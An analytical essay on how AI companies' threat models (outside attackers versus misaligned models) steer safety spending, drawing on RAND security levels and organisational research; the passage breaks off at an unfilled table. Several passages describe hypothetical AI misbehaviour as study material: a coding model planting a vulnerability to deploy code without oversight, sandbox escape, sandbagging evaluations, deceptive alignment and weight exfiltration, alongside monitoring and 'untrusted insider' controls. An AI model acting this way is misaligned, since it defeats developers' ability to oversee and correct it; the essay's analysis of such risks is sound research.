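# How an AI lab's dominant threat model shapes which risks it invests in

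## Outside adversaries and misaligned models: two pictures of danger

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, what could be harmed, and the means and resources involved. The term comes from computer security, but companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now apply it to the severe risks of their own products. Their threat models fall into two families. In one, the adversary is a person, such as a criminal or terrorist who uses an AI system to do harm, or a spy who steals it. In the other, the danger comes from the AI system itself, which may act against its developers' intent. A company can have threat models of both kinds, and the dominant one is the one it uses to set priorities when it cannot pursue everything.

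### Threat models in computer security

Security engineers describe attacks with a small set of terms. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the Web standards body, lays them out as a chain. A threat actor has goals, an asset is something of value, a vulnerability is a weakness the actor can exploit, an attack is the act of exploiting it, and harm is damage to people. Suppose an eavesdropper wants credit card numbers. The card number is the asset, the unencrypted connection is the vulnerability, reading the number as it crosses the network is the attack, a fraudulent purchase is the harm, and encryption is the defence. NIST's *threat modeling* entry, in the US standards agency's glossary, likewise covers both the attack side and the defence side of whatever needs protection.

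An adversary's resources matter as much as its aims. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for writers of internet standards, defines a threat model by the capabilities designers assume an attacker has, including information, computing power and control of the system. An attacker who can only read network traffic can steal a password, while one who can also write to the network can forge messages, which calls for further defences.

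Rescorla and Korver give threat models two purposes: to identify the threats that concern the designers, and to rule other threats explicitly out of scope. Designers have to exclude some threats, because an attacker with enough dedication and resources can defeat nearly any system. The usual threat model for the internet assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole connection but has not compromised the computers at either end. Engineers who use this model work mostly on protecting the connection, and much less on what happens when an attacker already controls one of the computers. W3C considers accepting a threat a legitimate response, as long as the designers record the decision. Choosing a threat model therefore also means choosing which threats to leave unaddressed, and at an AI company that choice may determine which dangers have no staff working on them.

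The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* reduces threat modeling to four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. A company that fears hackers and a company that fears its own model will disagree most about the last question, because they accept different evidence.

### Four kinds of risk from AI

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks by asking which party, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile machine. That gives four areas:

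- Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use one to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it has the information that they are false.
- Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
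- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues then set mistakes and structural risks aside and focus their technical programme on misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary safety engineering can make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and that addressing structural risks often requires norms and institutions that a developer can't create alone.

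"Knowingly" here covers any harmful behaviour whose cause lies inside the system or its training, including plain bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a system can be misaligned without having a secret plan. Misalignment can come from a flawed reward (specification gaming) or from a goal that fits the training data but goes wrong in new situations (goal misgeneralisation). Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal of its own, behaves well under evaluation and deliberately takes power away from people. That could end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In April 2025 they rated the chance of training producing harmful long-term goals anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and they had not yet observed it.

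This division has no separate category for espionage, the theft of a model or of research secrets, especially by or for a state. Shah and colleagues treat theft as a way for bad actors to reach dangerous abilities, and so as part of misuse. The difference between theft and misuse through the product matters considerably for a company's budget, because someone who steals the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) can run a private copy without the product's filters.

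Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. Reducing one risk can also increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

### RAND's five security levels

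For theft, the scale that later work has adopted comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study concentrates on weights because they contain the whole investment in one copyable object. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. RAND's researchers interviewed some thirty experts, listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could manage each. They then defined five security levels (SL) by the attacker that a company at each level could probably stop:

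- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and anyone who attacks targets indiscriminately.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for opportunities and spend moderate effort on any one target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that they can carry out more than 100 times a year.
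- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

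Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most AI companies stood between SL2 and SL3 of RAND's five security levels. Work on the top level, SL5, has since begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, starts with requirements that take years to plan, such as those for buildings and hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels from weights to research know-how, which is harder to protect because a brief conversation can give it away.

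Every attacker in RAND's definitions is a person or an organisation of people, and the insider at SL3 is an employee. Shah and colleagues extend the idea of an insider to AI, proposing to treat a possibly misaligned model as an "untrusted insider", with limited access and a log of its actions. Insider risk then means harm by any person or system that already has authorised access.

### One model, seen both ways

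A model that is good at finding software flaws fits either picture. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an unreleased research model found critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. The company published five attacks, including one that runs an attacker's code in the Chrome browser after a single click and one that does the same on Linux with no click.

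Safety staff who start from the outside adversary ask who would want such a model. They follow the procedure of Shah and colleagues, describing plausible ways a threat actor could cause severe harm and identifying the abilities each would require. They then set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. If tests show that the model has reached it, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens what users ask, restricts the riskiest functions to vetted customers and watches for suspicious accounts. It can also use the model to patch flaws before criminals find them. If the company doesn't release the model, adversaries can't misuse it through the product.

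Theft of the weights would defeat most of these measures. Filters and account checks run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but it is cheap to remove. Ladish reports that his research group removed it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A company worried about spies therefore needs to secure the weights even of a model it never sells.

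Staff who start from the model itself ask what it could do with the access it already has. Withholding the model from customers helps much less against this danger, because the company's researchers still run it on the company's machines. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding model whose developers reward it for the number of its code changes that go live. It acquires the goal of getting changes accepted, whatever their quality. Once it has wider permissions and lighter oversight, it submits a change containing a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code with no oversight at all. A model skilled at finding security flaws would be well equipped to do this. It might also find a way out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a company tests it. The defences against these risks are tight permissions, review of the code it writes and monitoring of its actions.

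A low score on a flaw-finding test reassures staff who worry about hackers, provided that the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. But staff who worry about the model may suspect that it scored low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists among the limitations the possibility that they are stronger than the company believes.

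The table compares the work that follows from each picture. Shah and colleagues supply most of the entries on tests, defences and evidence. The hiring row is partly an inference from the work itself, but two sources give it some direct support. RAND wants security staff with experience of state hackers, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Threat Intelligence team that disrupted malicious users across seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026.

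| | Outside adversary | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Dangerous abilities; whether a red team (testers who play the attacker) can get past the safeguards or reach the weights | Hidden abilities; whether the model can do damage when testers prompt or train it to try |
| Build | Refusal training, request filters, vetted access, weight security | Better oversight in training, sandboxes, limits on the model's own access |
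| Monitor | Customers' requests and accounts; access to the weights | The model's actions in training, testing and internal use; the code it submits |
| Hire | Threat-intelligence analysts, security engineers, specialists in weapons and hacking | Researchers in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and control |
| Evidence of safety | The model lacks the ability, or skilled testers fail to get at it | The model could not do severe harm if it tried, or the company would catch it, or there is good reason to think its aims are sound |

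The evidence in the right-hand column is harder to get. For misuse, Shah and colleagues report that red teams can already measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, though relating that measure to overall risk needs more research. For misalignment, the simplest argument is that the model is too weak to cause severe harm, but in April 2025 they expected that this argument might soon stop applying. An argument based on training requires showing that the training covered the situations the model will meet, and nobody knows how to do that well. They wrote that an argument based on understanding the model's internals was still far off.

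Sixteen months later Anthropic rested its case on eight claims, several of them stated as degrees of likelihood. It considered it "very unlikely" that a model had severe misalignment that pervaded its behaviour and went undetected in the company's tests. If such misalignment did exist, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. An executive cannot check a judgement with so many parts as easily as a test score.

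### What is scarce, and what else could explain the choices

Anthropic publishes on misuse and misalignment alike, so the two pictures can clearly coexist in one company. They come into competition over four resources.

One limited resource is skilled staff. Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024, according to Ladish, who guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Another is compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Monitoring takes compute, which is one reason to follow Shah and colleagues' suggestion that a monitor using little compute read everything and pass only the suspicious cases to a stronger one. A third is senior attention, since executives can follow only so many issues closely enough to act on them. The last is time, since safeguards can delay a release or slow research. RAND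 expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the levels below it. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

The idea that a threat model shapes these choices implies a causal chain. The people who run a company, or its risk work, have a view of where danger comes from. They write that view into the safety framework, the company's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does about them. The company then allocates staff, compute and monitoring according to the framework, and doesn't watch for dangers outside that view. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a company may name a risk in its framework and assign nobody to it, or fund work that isn't in the framework.

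Four other explanations could produce much the same spending.

Commercial incentive is the most obvious alternative explanation for what labs invest in. Stolen weights cost their owner money, so some security pays for itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the security that pays for itself falls well short of SL5, because each further layer costs the company much more while the benefits spread across society. Ladish thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4. If money drives investment, we would expect companies to neglect both the most sophisticated espionage and misalignment. Their managers' threat model would matter little.

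By contrast, a law or government contract that names certain risks obliges a company to address them whatever its leaders believe. Companies with very different leaders should therefore change which risks they invest in at about the same time, when the rules change.

A lab might also spend more on risks that are easier to measure. Staff can check whether a model has written a working exploit, but they have far more trouble detecting an aim that appears only in rare situations, or only when the model has no sign that it is being tested. If ease of measurement does affect spending, work on misalignment should grow as the tests for it improve.

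Finally, managers may underestimate capability. They can take misalignment seriously in principle and still think current models are too weak for it to matter. They can make the same error about outside adversaries. RAND cautions that its assessments may understate the threat because most of the advanced state operations its experts know of never became public. If underestimated capability is the cause, a convincing demonstration should lead managers to shift resources even if nobody changes their mind about who or what is dangerous.

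These explanations are hard to separate, partly because each can affect spending either directly or by changing the company's threat model. A law on biological weapons may lead a company to hire biologists, who then bring their own sense of what to worry about. So a match between a company's stated fears and its budget is weak evidence that the fears shaped the budget. Stronger evidence would include whether the fears or the spending came first, who inside the company pressed for a measure, and whether competitors under the same laws and market pressures chose differently.

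## How professional background steers what an organisation notices

The people who assess risk at an AI lab shape its threat model, and through it the budget. If training and career affect which dangers someone notices, a risk team made up mostly of security engineers may see different threats from a team of machine-learning researchers, even when both have the same facts. Organisational researchers have studied this idea since the 1950s and have found only mixed evidence that a career narrows an individual manager's view. The evidence that whole organisations develop lasting blind spots is stronger, although it comes mainly from histories of single organisations.

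### What managers saw in one business case

The best-known experiment is DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon's *Selective Perception* (1958). Twenty-three middle managers from one large manufacturer read a long description of a steel company, then each named the problem that a new company president should deal with first. Their instructor had reminded them to think as the head of the whole company would, but five of the six sales managers named sales, compared with five of the 17 others. Most of the production managers named the way the company was organised.

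| Department | Managers | Named sales | Named organisation | Named human relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Dearborn and Simon concluded that managers notice what their own department's work has taught them to notice, even when an instructor asks them to take a wider view. The accountants don't fit this neatly, since three of the four named sales. Dearborn and Simon explained this by pointing out that these three analysed product profitability and often dealt with the sales staff. That may be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the answers.

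The sample is also too small to be strong evidence. If department made no difference, a gap at least this large in the sales managers' favour would still occur by chance about three or four times in a hundred. If just one of them had named a different problem, that figure would have been about 13 in a hundred. Nobody had assigned the managers to departments at random either, so someone who already thought a great deal about customers may have gone into sales for that reason.

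James Walsh re-tested the finding thirty years later in *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988). He collected managers' entire work histories, whereas Dearborn and Simon had recorded only their current departments. He also measured which factors the managers considered important to a company's success, and measured in three ways how they handled information in a loosely defined business problem. A manager's field of experience did not predict their beliefs about success, and those beliefs were only slightly related to the information they used. In Walsh's words, the managers "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors". He also doubted that Dearborn and Simon's data supported their conclusion.

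In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) investigated why the two earlier studies disagreed. They repeated the experiment, asking some managers for "the most important problem" and others for "all of the important problems". The second group named a wider range of problems, and Beyer and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had disagreed because they used different procedures. They found some links between experience and perception, but these were mostly negative. A manager's experience may therefore do more to make them overlook some problems than to help them spot others, which Beyer and colleagues called "selective imperception".

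These re-tests badly weaken the broad claim that a career blinds managers to everything outside their field. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that managers who may name only one problem tend to name one close to their own work. The narrower claim is the one that matters for a company's dominant threat model, because a risk committee that has to pick its top threat is in much the same position as Dearborn and Simon's managers. The same committee may give a much less lopsided answer if it has to list every serious threat.

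Evidence from working executives is mixed too. *Functional Background as a Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), a field study, found that executives' backgrounds affected which changes they noticed in their own organisation's effectiveness, but not which changes they noticed in the business environment. If the same holds for risk work, a security engineer and an alignment researcher might notice the same threats but disagree about whether the company's defences are working.

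Colleagues may influence executives' beliefs more than their own work experience does. *Determinants of Executive Beliefs* compared functional experience and social influence among senior executives as explanations for what they believe, and social influence explained the beliefs better. This suggests that a profession's outlook could spread to people who never trained in it because they work alongside people who did, and that a lone outsider on a team with a shared background may come round to the team's view.

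Some of the confusion probably comes from the difficulty of measuring perception. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996) reviews earlier attempts to check managers' perceptions against outside data. One study asked 102 managers in 22 firms how uncertain their business environment was and compared their answers with the volatility in financial records. The correlations ran from −0.29 to +0.07, so on average the managers' impressions were almost unrelated to the records. The managers may have been wrong, but the questionnaires may also have been at fault. A manager whose industry usually grows by 3 per cent a year will call 10 per cent growth "dynamic", while one used to 30 per cent will call it "static". Respondents may also not understand the terms as researchers intend. When Starbuck and Mezias asked executives whether their organisations were "organic" or "mechanistic", one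 wrote back, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make it?" A null result in this literature may therefore mean that background has no effect, or that the instruments were too crude to detect one.

### From a leader's past to a company's strategy

Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason extended the idea from individual managers to whole companies in *Upper Echelons* (1984), arguing that a company's strategy and performance partly reflect the experience and values of its top managers. According to *Upper echelons theory*, an overview from Newcastle University, Hambrick and Mason reasoned that a strategic situation contains far more than anyone can take in, so executives use mental shortcuts and fall back on experience. For example, they may treat an unprecedented shock like an earlier crisis they handled.

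Hambrick and Mason described a series of filters. An executive looks at only part of the company's surroundings, notices only part of what is in view, and interprets that part using existing knowledge and values before making a choice. Two leaders with different pasts can therefore choose different strategies in the same situation without either reasoning badly.

Top executives seldom agree to take psychological tests, so Hambrick and Mason proposed using observable traits such as age, education and job history as stand-ins for how executives think. They admitted that this bypassed complex psychological questions. It also made their theory easy to test from public records, and many researchers have since found correlations between executives' traits and what their companies do. But studies of the steps in between, such as those by Walsh and by Beyer and colleagues, often fail to find the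 filtering that the theory relies on. Background might still predict strategy for a different reason. For instance, a board that has already decided to grow through acquisitions may appoint a chief executive from finance to make them.

Even the correlations are unreliable. *How Influential is Experience?* (Stimpert and Duhaime, 2008) describes two 1980s studies of how large firms enter new lines of business. Both tested whether chief executives with a background in finance, accounting or law tended to buy other companies, while those from production or marketing tended to build new businesses internally. One study found the pattern and the other did not, although their samples were comparable. Stimpert and Duhaime then ran their own survey of top managers, which identified three broad sets of beliefs about how to run a diversified firm and found no association between those beliefs and the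 managers' careers. One explanation, from researchers who study managers' thinking directly, is that two people can have the same job history and draw quite different lessons from it.

Under the theory, a leader's background can affect strategy only if the leader has real choices. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein made this condition explicit in 1987 with the concept of managerial discretion, defined as "latitude of managerial action". Discretion depends on the environment, the organisation and the leader. Strict regulation or fierce competition can leave only one workable option, and an organisation's own habits can limit choice just as much. A leader may also fail to see options that exist.

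Researchers can test upper echelons theory against the rival explanations of spending by comparing cases where leaders have more and less discretion. If leaders' backgrounds drive a company's risk priorities, companies should differ most where laws and customers leave leaders the most room to choose. It would count against the theory if companies with very different leaders chose the same priorities before any law existed.

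### Attention as something a company distributes

William Ocasio put much less weight on individuals. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), he argued that nobody can predict what people in a company will think and do from their personal characteristics alone, because so much depends on the situation in which the company places them. His subject is organisational attention, the limited set of issues that an organisation's decision-makers notice, interpret, spend time on and act on. Attention in his sense also covers "answers", the routines, projects and programmes available to a company as responses.

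His argument has three steps. The first is that an individual can concentrate on only a few issues at once, and concentrating on one makes it harder to perceive and act on the rest. Practice eases this limit for familiar tasks, as when an experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but new problems still need deliberate attention.

The situation also affects what people concentrate on, and so can change their behaviour without changing their character. As evidence, Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones. They dropped even less where a single piece of litter lay in an otherwise clean space, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering.

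Finally, the company creates these situations by deciding who meets whom, how often and with what agenda. In Ocasio's example, committee members who meet in a factory are more likely to think about production problems, while a meeting away from the office may produce less familiar ideas. The agenda and length of the meeting determine which issues come up and how much thought each one gets.

Ocasio names four structures that control this distribution:

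- Rules of the game are the mostly unwritten assumptions about what matters and how to succeed. Ocasio points to Microsoft, whose chief executive Bill Gates believed that the company's greatest challenge was to exploit each successive shift in computing technology. IBM's early failure to grasp what the personal computer meant served as the warning. When Netscape took an early lead in internet software, Microsoft responded quickly and put much of its development effort into the internet.
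- Players are people with enough influence to direct others' attention, whether or not they take part in a decision. A chief executive may shape what the board's pay committee discusses without attending its meetings.
- Structural positions, or posts, give their holders time to work on certain problems and licence to ignore others.
- Resources include the staff, money and technology already in place. Decision-makers tend to favour responses that the company already knows how to carry out.

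If a company's executives hear about attempted break-ins every Monday but discuss odd model behaviour once a quarter, they will learn of an attempted theft within a week, while a strange test result may wait for months. This could happen even if every executive considered the model the greater danger. The company's working priorities would then differ from its leaders' stated beliefs, and replacing the leaders would do little unless the new ones also changed the meeting schedule.

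Ocasio also distinguishes adopting a plan from carrying it out. An executive committee may approve a strategy in one meeting, but implementing it takes many later decisions, made by other people in meetings with their own agendas. A lab can name a risk in its safety framework and then overlook it in any of these later decisions.

The weakness of this account is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. Ocasio assembled it from existing research and did not test it as a whole. It has four structures and several mechanisms linking them, so a historian can nearly always find some meeting or post to explain why a company missed a threat. The theory is more useful when someone specifies in advance which change should matter. For example, putting new people in the same posts should change what gets noticed if background matters more, while giving the same people new duties should change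 it if posts and meetings matter more.

### Why nuclear planners left out fire

Lynn Eden's history *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how, for about half a century, US nuclear planners left fire out of their predictions of how much damage each weapon would do. They calculated the damage from blast, the wave of pressure that knocks buildings down. Yet fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima, and earlier American incendiary raids had burned large parts of Tokyo and other Japanese cities.

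When a nuclear weapon of about 300 kilotons explodes over a city, fire often destroys a far larger area than blast does. Eden describes one exploding above the Pentagon and starting a single mass fire that would cover roughly 40 to 65 square miles within tens of minutes. Because planners left fire out, they underestimated the damage each weapon could do, and Eden argues that the United States therefore built more warheads, and more powerful ones, than its war plans required.

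Eden explains the omission through what she calls an organisational frame, the shared way an organisation defines a problem and what counts as a solution. She traces the frame to the years before the Second World War, when American air officers developed a doctrine of precision bombing. To knock out particular factories, the air force needed to know how explosives damage particular structures, so it recruited people who could work that out. During the war the government also employed fire protection engineers to plan incendiary attacks, and they learned a great deal about how cities burn. But their work never became central to how the air force predicted damage.

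After the war the difference grew. The military kept a group of specialists in structural damage and paid for research by civil engineers. At nuclear tests, researchers put up buildings and measured what the blast did to them. Analysts used the results to give each type of target a number for its vulnerability to blast, which planners could use to look up the weapon needed to destroy it. There was no comparable programme or set of numbers for fire, and few people inside the organisation were in a position to ask for them. As blast predictions became more precise, estimates of fire damage looked less scientific by comparison.

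The frame nearly changed. From the late 1970s, the physicist Harold Brode, who had made his name in blast research, worked with colleagues on methods for predicting fire damage. The government came close to adopting fire predictions for nuclear planning in the early 1990s, then dropped the effort.

Officials replied that fire is harder to predict than blast. Blast follows fairly regular physical laws, whereas fire depends on the weather, on what buildings contain and on whether the flames spread. A planner who must guarantee that a target will be destroyed has good reason to count only the damage they can be sure of. On this view, planners excluded fire damage because they were cautious, not because of their professional background.

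Eden answers that blast damage was more predictable than fire damage largely because more effort had gone into studying it. Blast damage had also looked uncertain until the government spent years testing it. A nuclear weapon starts fires over such a wide area at once that they merge and create their own winds, so local conditions matter less than they do in an ordinary fire. Her answer is persuasive about why fire research stayed immature, but we can't know how good fire predictions would have become with equal funding, because nobody ran that programme.

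The dispute affects how to explain an AI company's spending. Eden's history suggests that ease of measurement and the threat model can reinforce each other, because an organisation develops good measurements for the danger it already takes seriously, then uses them to justify further spending on that danger. So even if a company invests in the risks it can measure, its threat model may still be the original cause, because the company may have learned to measure those risks only after choosing to focus on them.

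### Macroeconomists at the Federal Reserve

Eden's planners had no routine way to represent fire in their calculations. In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz studied US central bank officials in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. These officials did discuss most of the relevant facts, but failed to see how serious they were.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, releases transcripts of its meetings about five years later, so researchers can follow what members thought at the time without relying on their memories. Fligstein and his co-authors combined computer analysis of the transcripts' vocabulary with close reading.

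The public record already shows how the committee misjudged the timing. On 7 August 2007 it left interest rates at 5.25 per cent and called inflation its main concern. Two days later the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage assets. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee held rates at 2 per cent and still expressed significant concern about inflation.

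Fligstein and his co-authors argue that the committee understood the economy mainly through macroeconomics, the study of totals such as output, employment and inflation. In the macroeconomic models of the time, housing mattered because of construction and household spending, so a fall in house prices would slow growth, perhaps noticeably, but would not bring down the financial system. To see that danger, the members needed to connect three facts: homeowners were defaulting, banks had packaged their mortgages into securities, and financial firms across the world held those securities or borrowed against them. The members discussed all three, but macroeconomics did little to help them make the connection.

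The transcripts also show members interpreting bad news hopefully, as an exception or as within the normal range. Fligstein and his co-authors relate this to "positive asymmetry", a sociological term for the tendency to picture the best outcome more clearly than the worst. They add that every frame limits what people can understand, so the committee's mistake came from the content of its frame and not just from having one.

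The main objection is that almost everyone else missed the crisis too. Bankers, credit-rating agencies and professional investors had different training, and many lost fortunes. If people outside macroeconomics made the same error, macroeconomic training can't be the whole explanation. Cheap credit, poor data and a long period without a major banking crisis could have misled all of them.

By the end of April 2008 the committee had already cut rates from 5.25 to 2 per cent, and the Federal Reserve had helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. The committee's members clearly knew that something was wrong in finance, but they underestimated how far the damage would spread. That failure is harder to attribute to their training, because people can misjudge the size of a problem for many reasons.

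The transcripts are good evidence of how the committee reasoned, but weaker evidence that people with other backgrounds would have reasoned better. Comparing members with different careers, or central banks with differently trained staff, would test that more directly. Even then, the members' duties might explain part of the result. US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, so a former banker on the committee would also have had to spend much of each meeting on inflation and jobs.

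### When frames compete inside a firm

The nuclear planners and the central bankers each had one frame that dominated for years. Many companies have several at once, and Sarah Kaplan's *Framing Contests* (2008) describes how one comes to prevail. Kaplan observed daily work at a communications technology company, which she calls CommCorp, after the telecoms boom had collapsed. Managers had to decide which new technologies to fund when nobody knew where the market was going.

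People at CommCorp disagreed about what was happening in the market and what kind of project would be a sensible response. When their frames conflicted, they tried to make their own prevail. Some questioned the credibility of an opponent or the opponent's view. Others redescribed a project to fit the concerns of people whose support they needed. The company could act if enough colleagues came to share a frame, but it tended to postpone the decision if they remained divided.

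Kaplan found that framing was part of the struggle for influence from the start. A skilful advocate could gain influence by persuading others to see the problem differently, particularly when uncertainty had weakened confidence in the old view. Kaplan uses this to argue against two simpler accounts. One is that managers sincerely see the world in a certain way and act accordingly. The other is that powerful managers do what suits them and justify it afterwards.

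This offers an account of how a minority view might win before a disaster proves it right, which the nuclear history and the Federal Reserve study mostly lack. An alignment researcher who wants money from executives worried about hackers, for example, could present a misaligned model as an untrusted insider, as Shah and colleagues do. The executives might agree without changing their beliefs. But the new description could also change the work, since a security department may fund access controls for the "insider" and not research into why the model misbehaves.

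Kaplan studied a single company at an unusually uncertain time, and an observer can't easily separate the appeal of an argument from the standing of the person making it. Her findings are most useful as a guide to what to look for when a company's official priorities change after an argument, such as who was arguing and whether they had to restate their concern in someone else's terms.

### What to expect when one profession does the risk work

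If an organisation draws almost all of its risk staff from one profession, the experiments on individual managers give only modest reason to expect each of them to have a narrow view. Eden's history gives more reason to worry about what the group will build over time. The staff will get better at measuring the harms they already know how to measure, and will find it easier each year to defend spending on them. A newcomer may then see one mature field and one speculative one, and assume the difference reflects the risks themselves rather than how much work has gone into measuring each.

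The organisation will probably still have records of the dangers it neglects. Federal Reserve officials, for example, discussed defaults, mortgage securities and trouble at the banks. It is therefore more useful to check whether somebody has the job of connecting the warnings, and can get time with the people who control money and staff, than to check only whether a risk appears in the organisation's reports.

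Agreement within such a team should also count for less than it seems to. Starbuck and Mezias note that several studies found accurate averages in groups where almost every individual was wrong. This can happen when people err in different directions and their errors cancel out. Colleagues who share the same training and sources are more likely to err in the same direction, so asking more of them won't help much. Rank can add another bias, since Starbuck and Mezias also report that people of higher status generally view their organisation more favourably.

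A uniform team has advantages. *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons* (2010), an article on how executives handled information during the financial crisis, draws on earlier research to suggest that similar people make decisions faster and may do better in a stable environment. A group of experienced security engineers might therefore suit a company facing criminals whose methods change slowly. Uniformity becomes more of a disadvantage when the threat changes faster than the profession does, or when no single profession covers a new danger.

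These studies suggest that hiring from several fields may not be enough to change which risks a lab notices. If executives take their beliefs largely from one another, a few new recruits may soon think like everyone else. Ocasio's theory suggests giving the neglected risk a regular place on the agenda and making a senior person answerable for it. Having the team list all the serious risks before ranking them would be even simpler, and the experiment by Beyer and colleagues suggests it could help. If either change shifted priorities without a change of staff, the team's procedures would seem to matter more than its professional background.

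### The selection problem

All of this evidence is subject to the selection problem. An organisation may choose people because they already hold its view, and people may choose a profession or an employer that fits the view they already hold. For example, a company whose leaders fear hackers will hire many security engineers and set a large security budget. An outsider who later sees both may conclude that the engineers' training shaped the budget, although the leaders' fear produced both.

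In Eden's account of the nuclear case, the air force's doctrine came first, and the air force then recruited experts who suited it. Their background helped to keep the frame in place for decades, but it didn't create it. Similarly, a central bank with a legal duty to control inflation has an obvious reason to appoint macroeconomists. In both organisations, an earlier decision could have had its effect through the choice of professional staff.

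Specialists' backgrounds can still matter when a founder's threat model determined who was hired. Suppose a founder worried about theft hires twenty security specialists and then leaves. If the specialists keep choosing projects and recruiting people like themselves, the company may keep the founder's threat model even after the evidence no longer supports it. The specialists would be sustaining a choice the founder made. Anyone who wanted to change the company's priorities would need to know whether the leaders or the specialists were maintaining them. Replacing the specialists would do little if the leaders hired similar people, and if the specialists controlled the detailed decisions, it would not help much to persuade the leaders.

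Researchers can separate selection from the effect of background by comparing newcomers with the people who chose them. Wedell-Wedellsborg, in a thesis on how the world's largest companies replace their top managers, compares each new executive's experience with that of the predecessor and the existing team. Researchers can also compare dates, because if the budget changed before the specialists arrived, their training cannot have caused the first change, although it may have caused later ones.

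The best evidence for the influence of professional background comes from cases where an organisation gets people it did not pick for their views. A merger may put a new team under an old manager, or a sudden resignation may leave a department with a temporary head from another field. At an AI company, a security chief might unexpectedly take charge of alignment research while the law and the market stayed the same. If the research then moved steadily towards access controls and intrusion detection, that would be better evidence than any count of staff degrees.

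## Who runs risk work at the AI companies

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people with backgrounds in corporate security and investigations protect the company's systems and look for customers who abuse its products. Machine-learning researchers run most of the other risk work, including much of the testing of whether models can help with biological weapons and hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought in former intelligence and defence officials as directors and advisers. Those officials arrived after the companies had begun work on espionage and misuse, so their appointments are poor evidence that leaders' backgrounds made those risks a priority. The upheavals in OpenAI's alignment teams are harder to interpret because most coincided with a struggle over power, money or speed.

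### Six kinds of work and the people in charge

Security staff protect model weights and research secrets, threat-intelligence analysts track down customers who misuse the models, and safeguards teams build refusals and filters. Capability testers measure how much a new model could help an attacker. Alignment researchers work on the model's goals, and interpretability researchers look for evidence of those goals inside the model.

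The table lists a senior person for each kind of work and the field they worked in before. The year is when they took the post or when a public record shows them in it. Some may have moved since.

| Work | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
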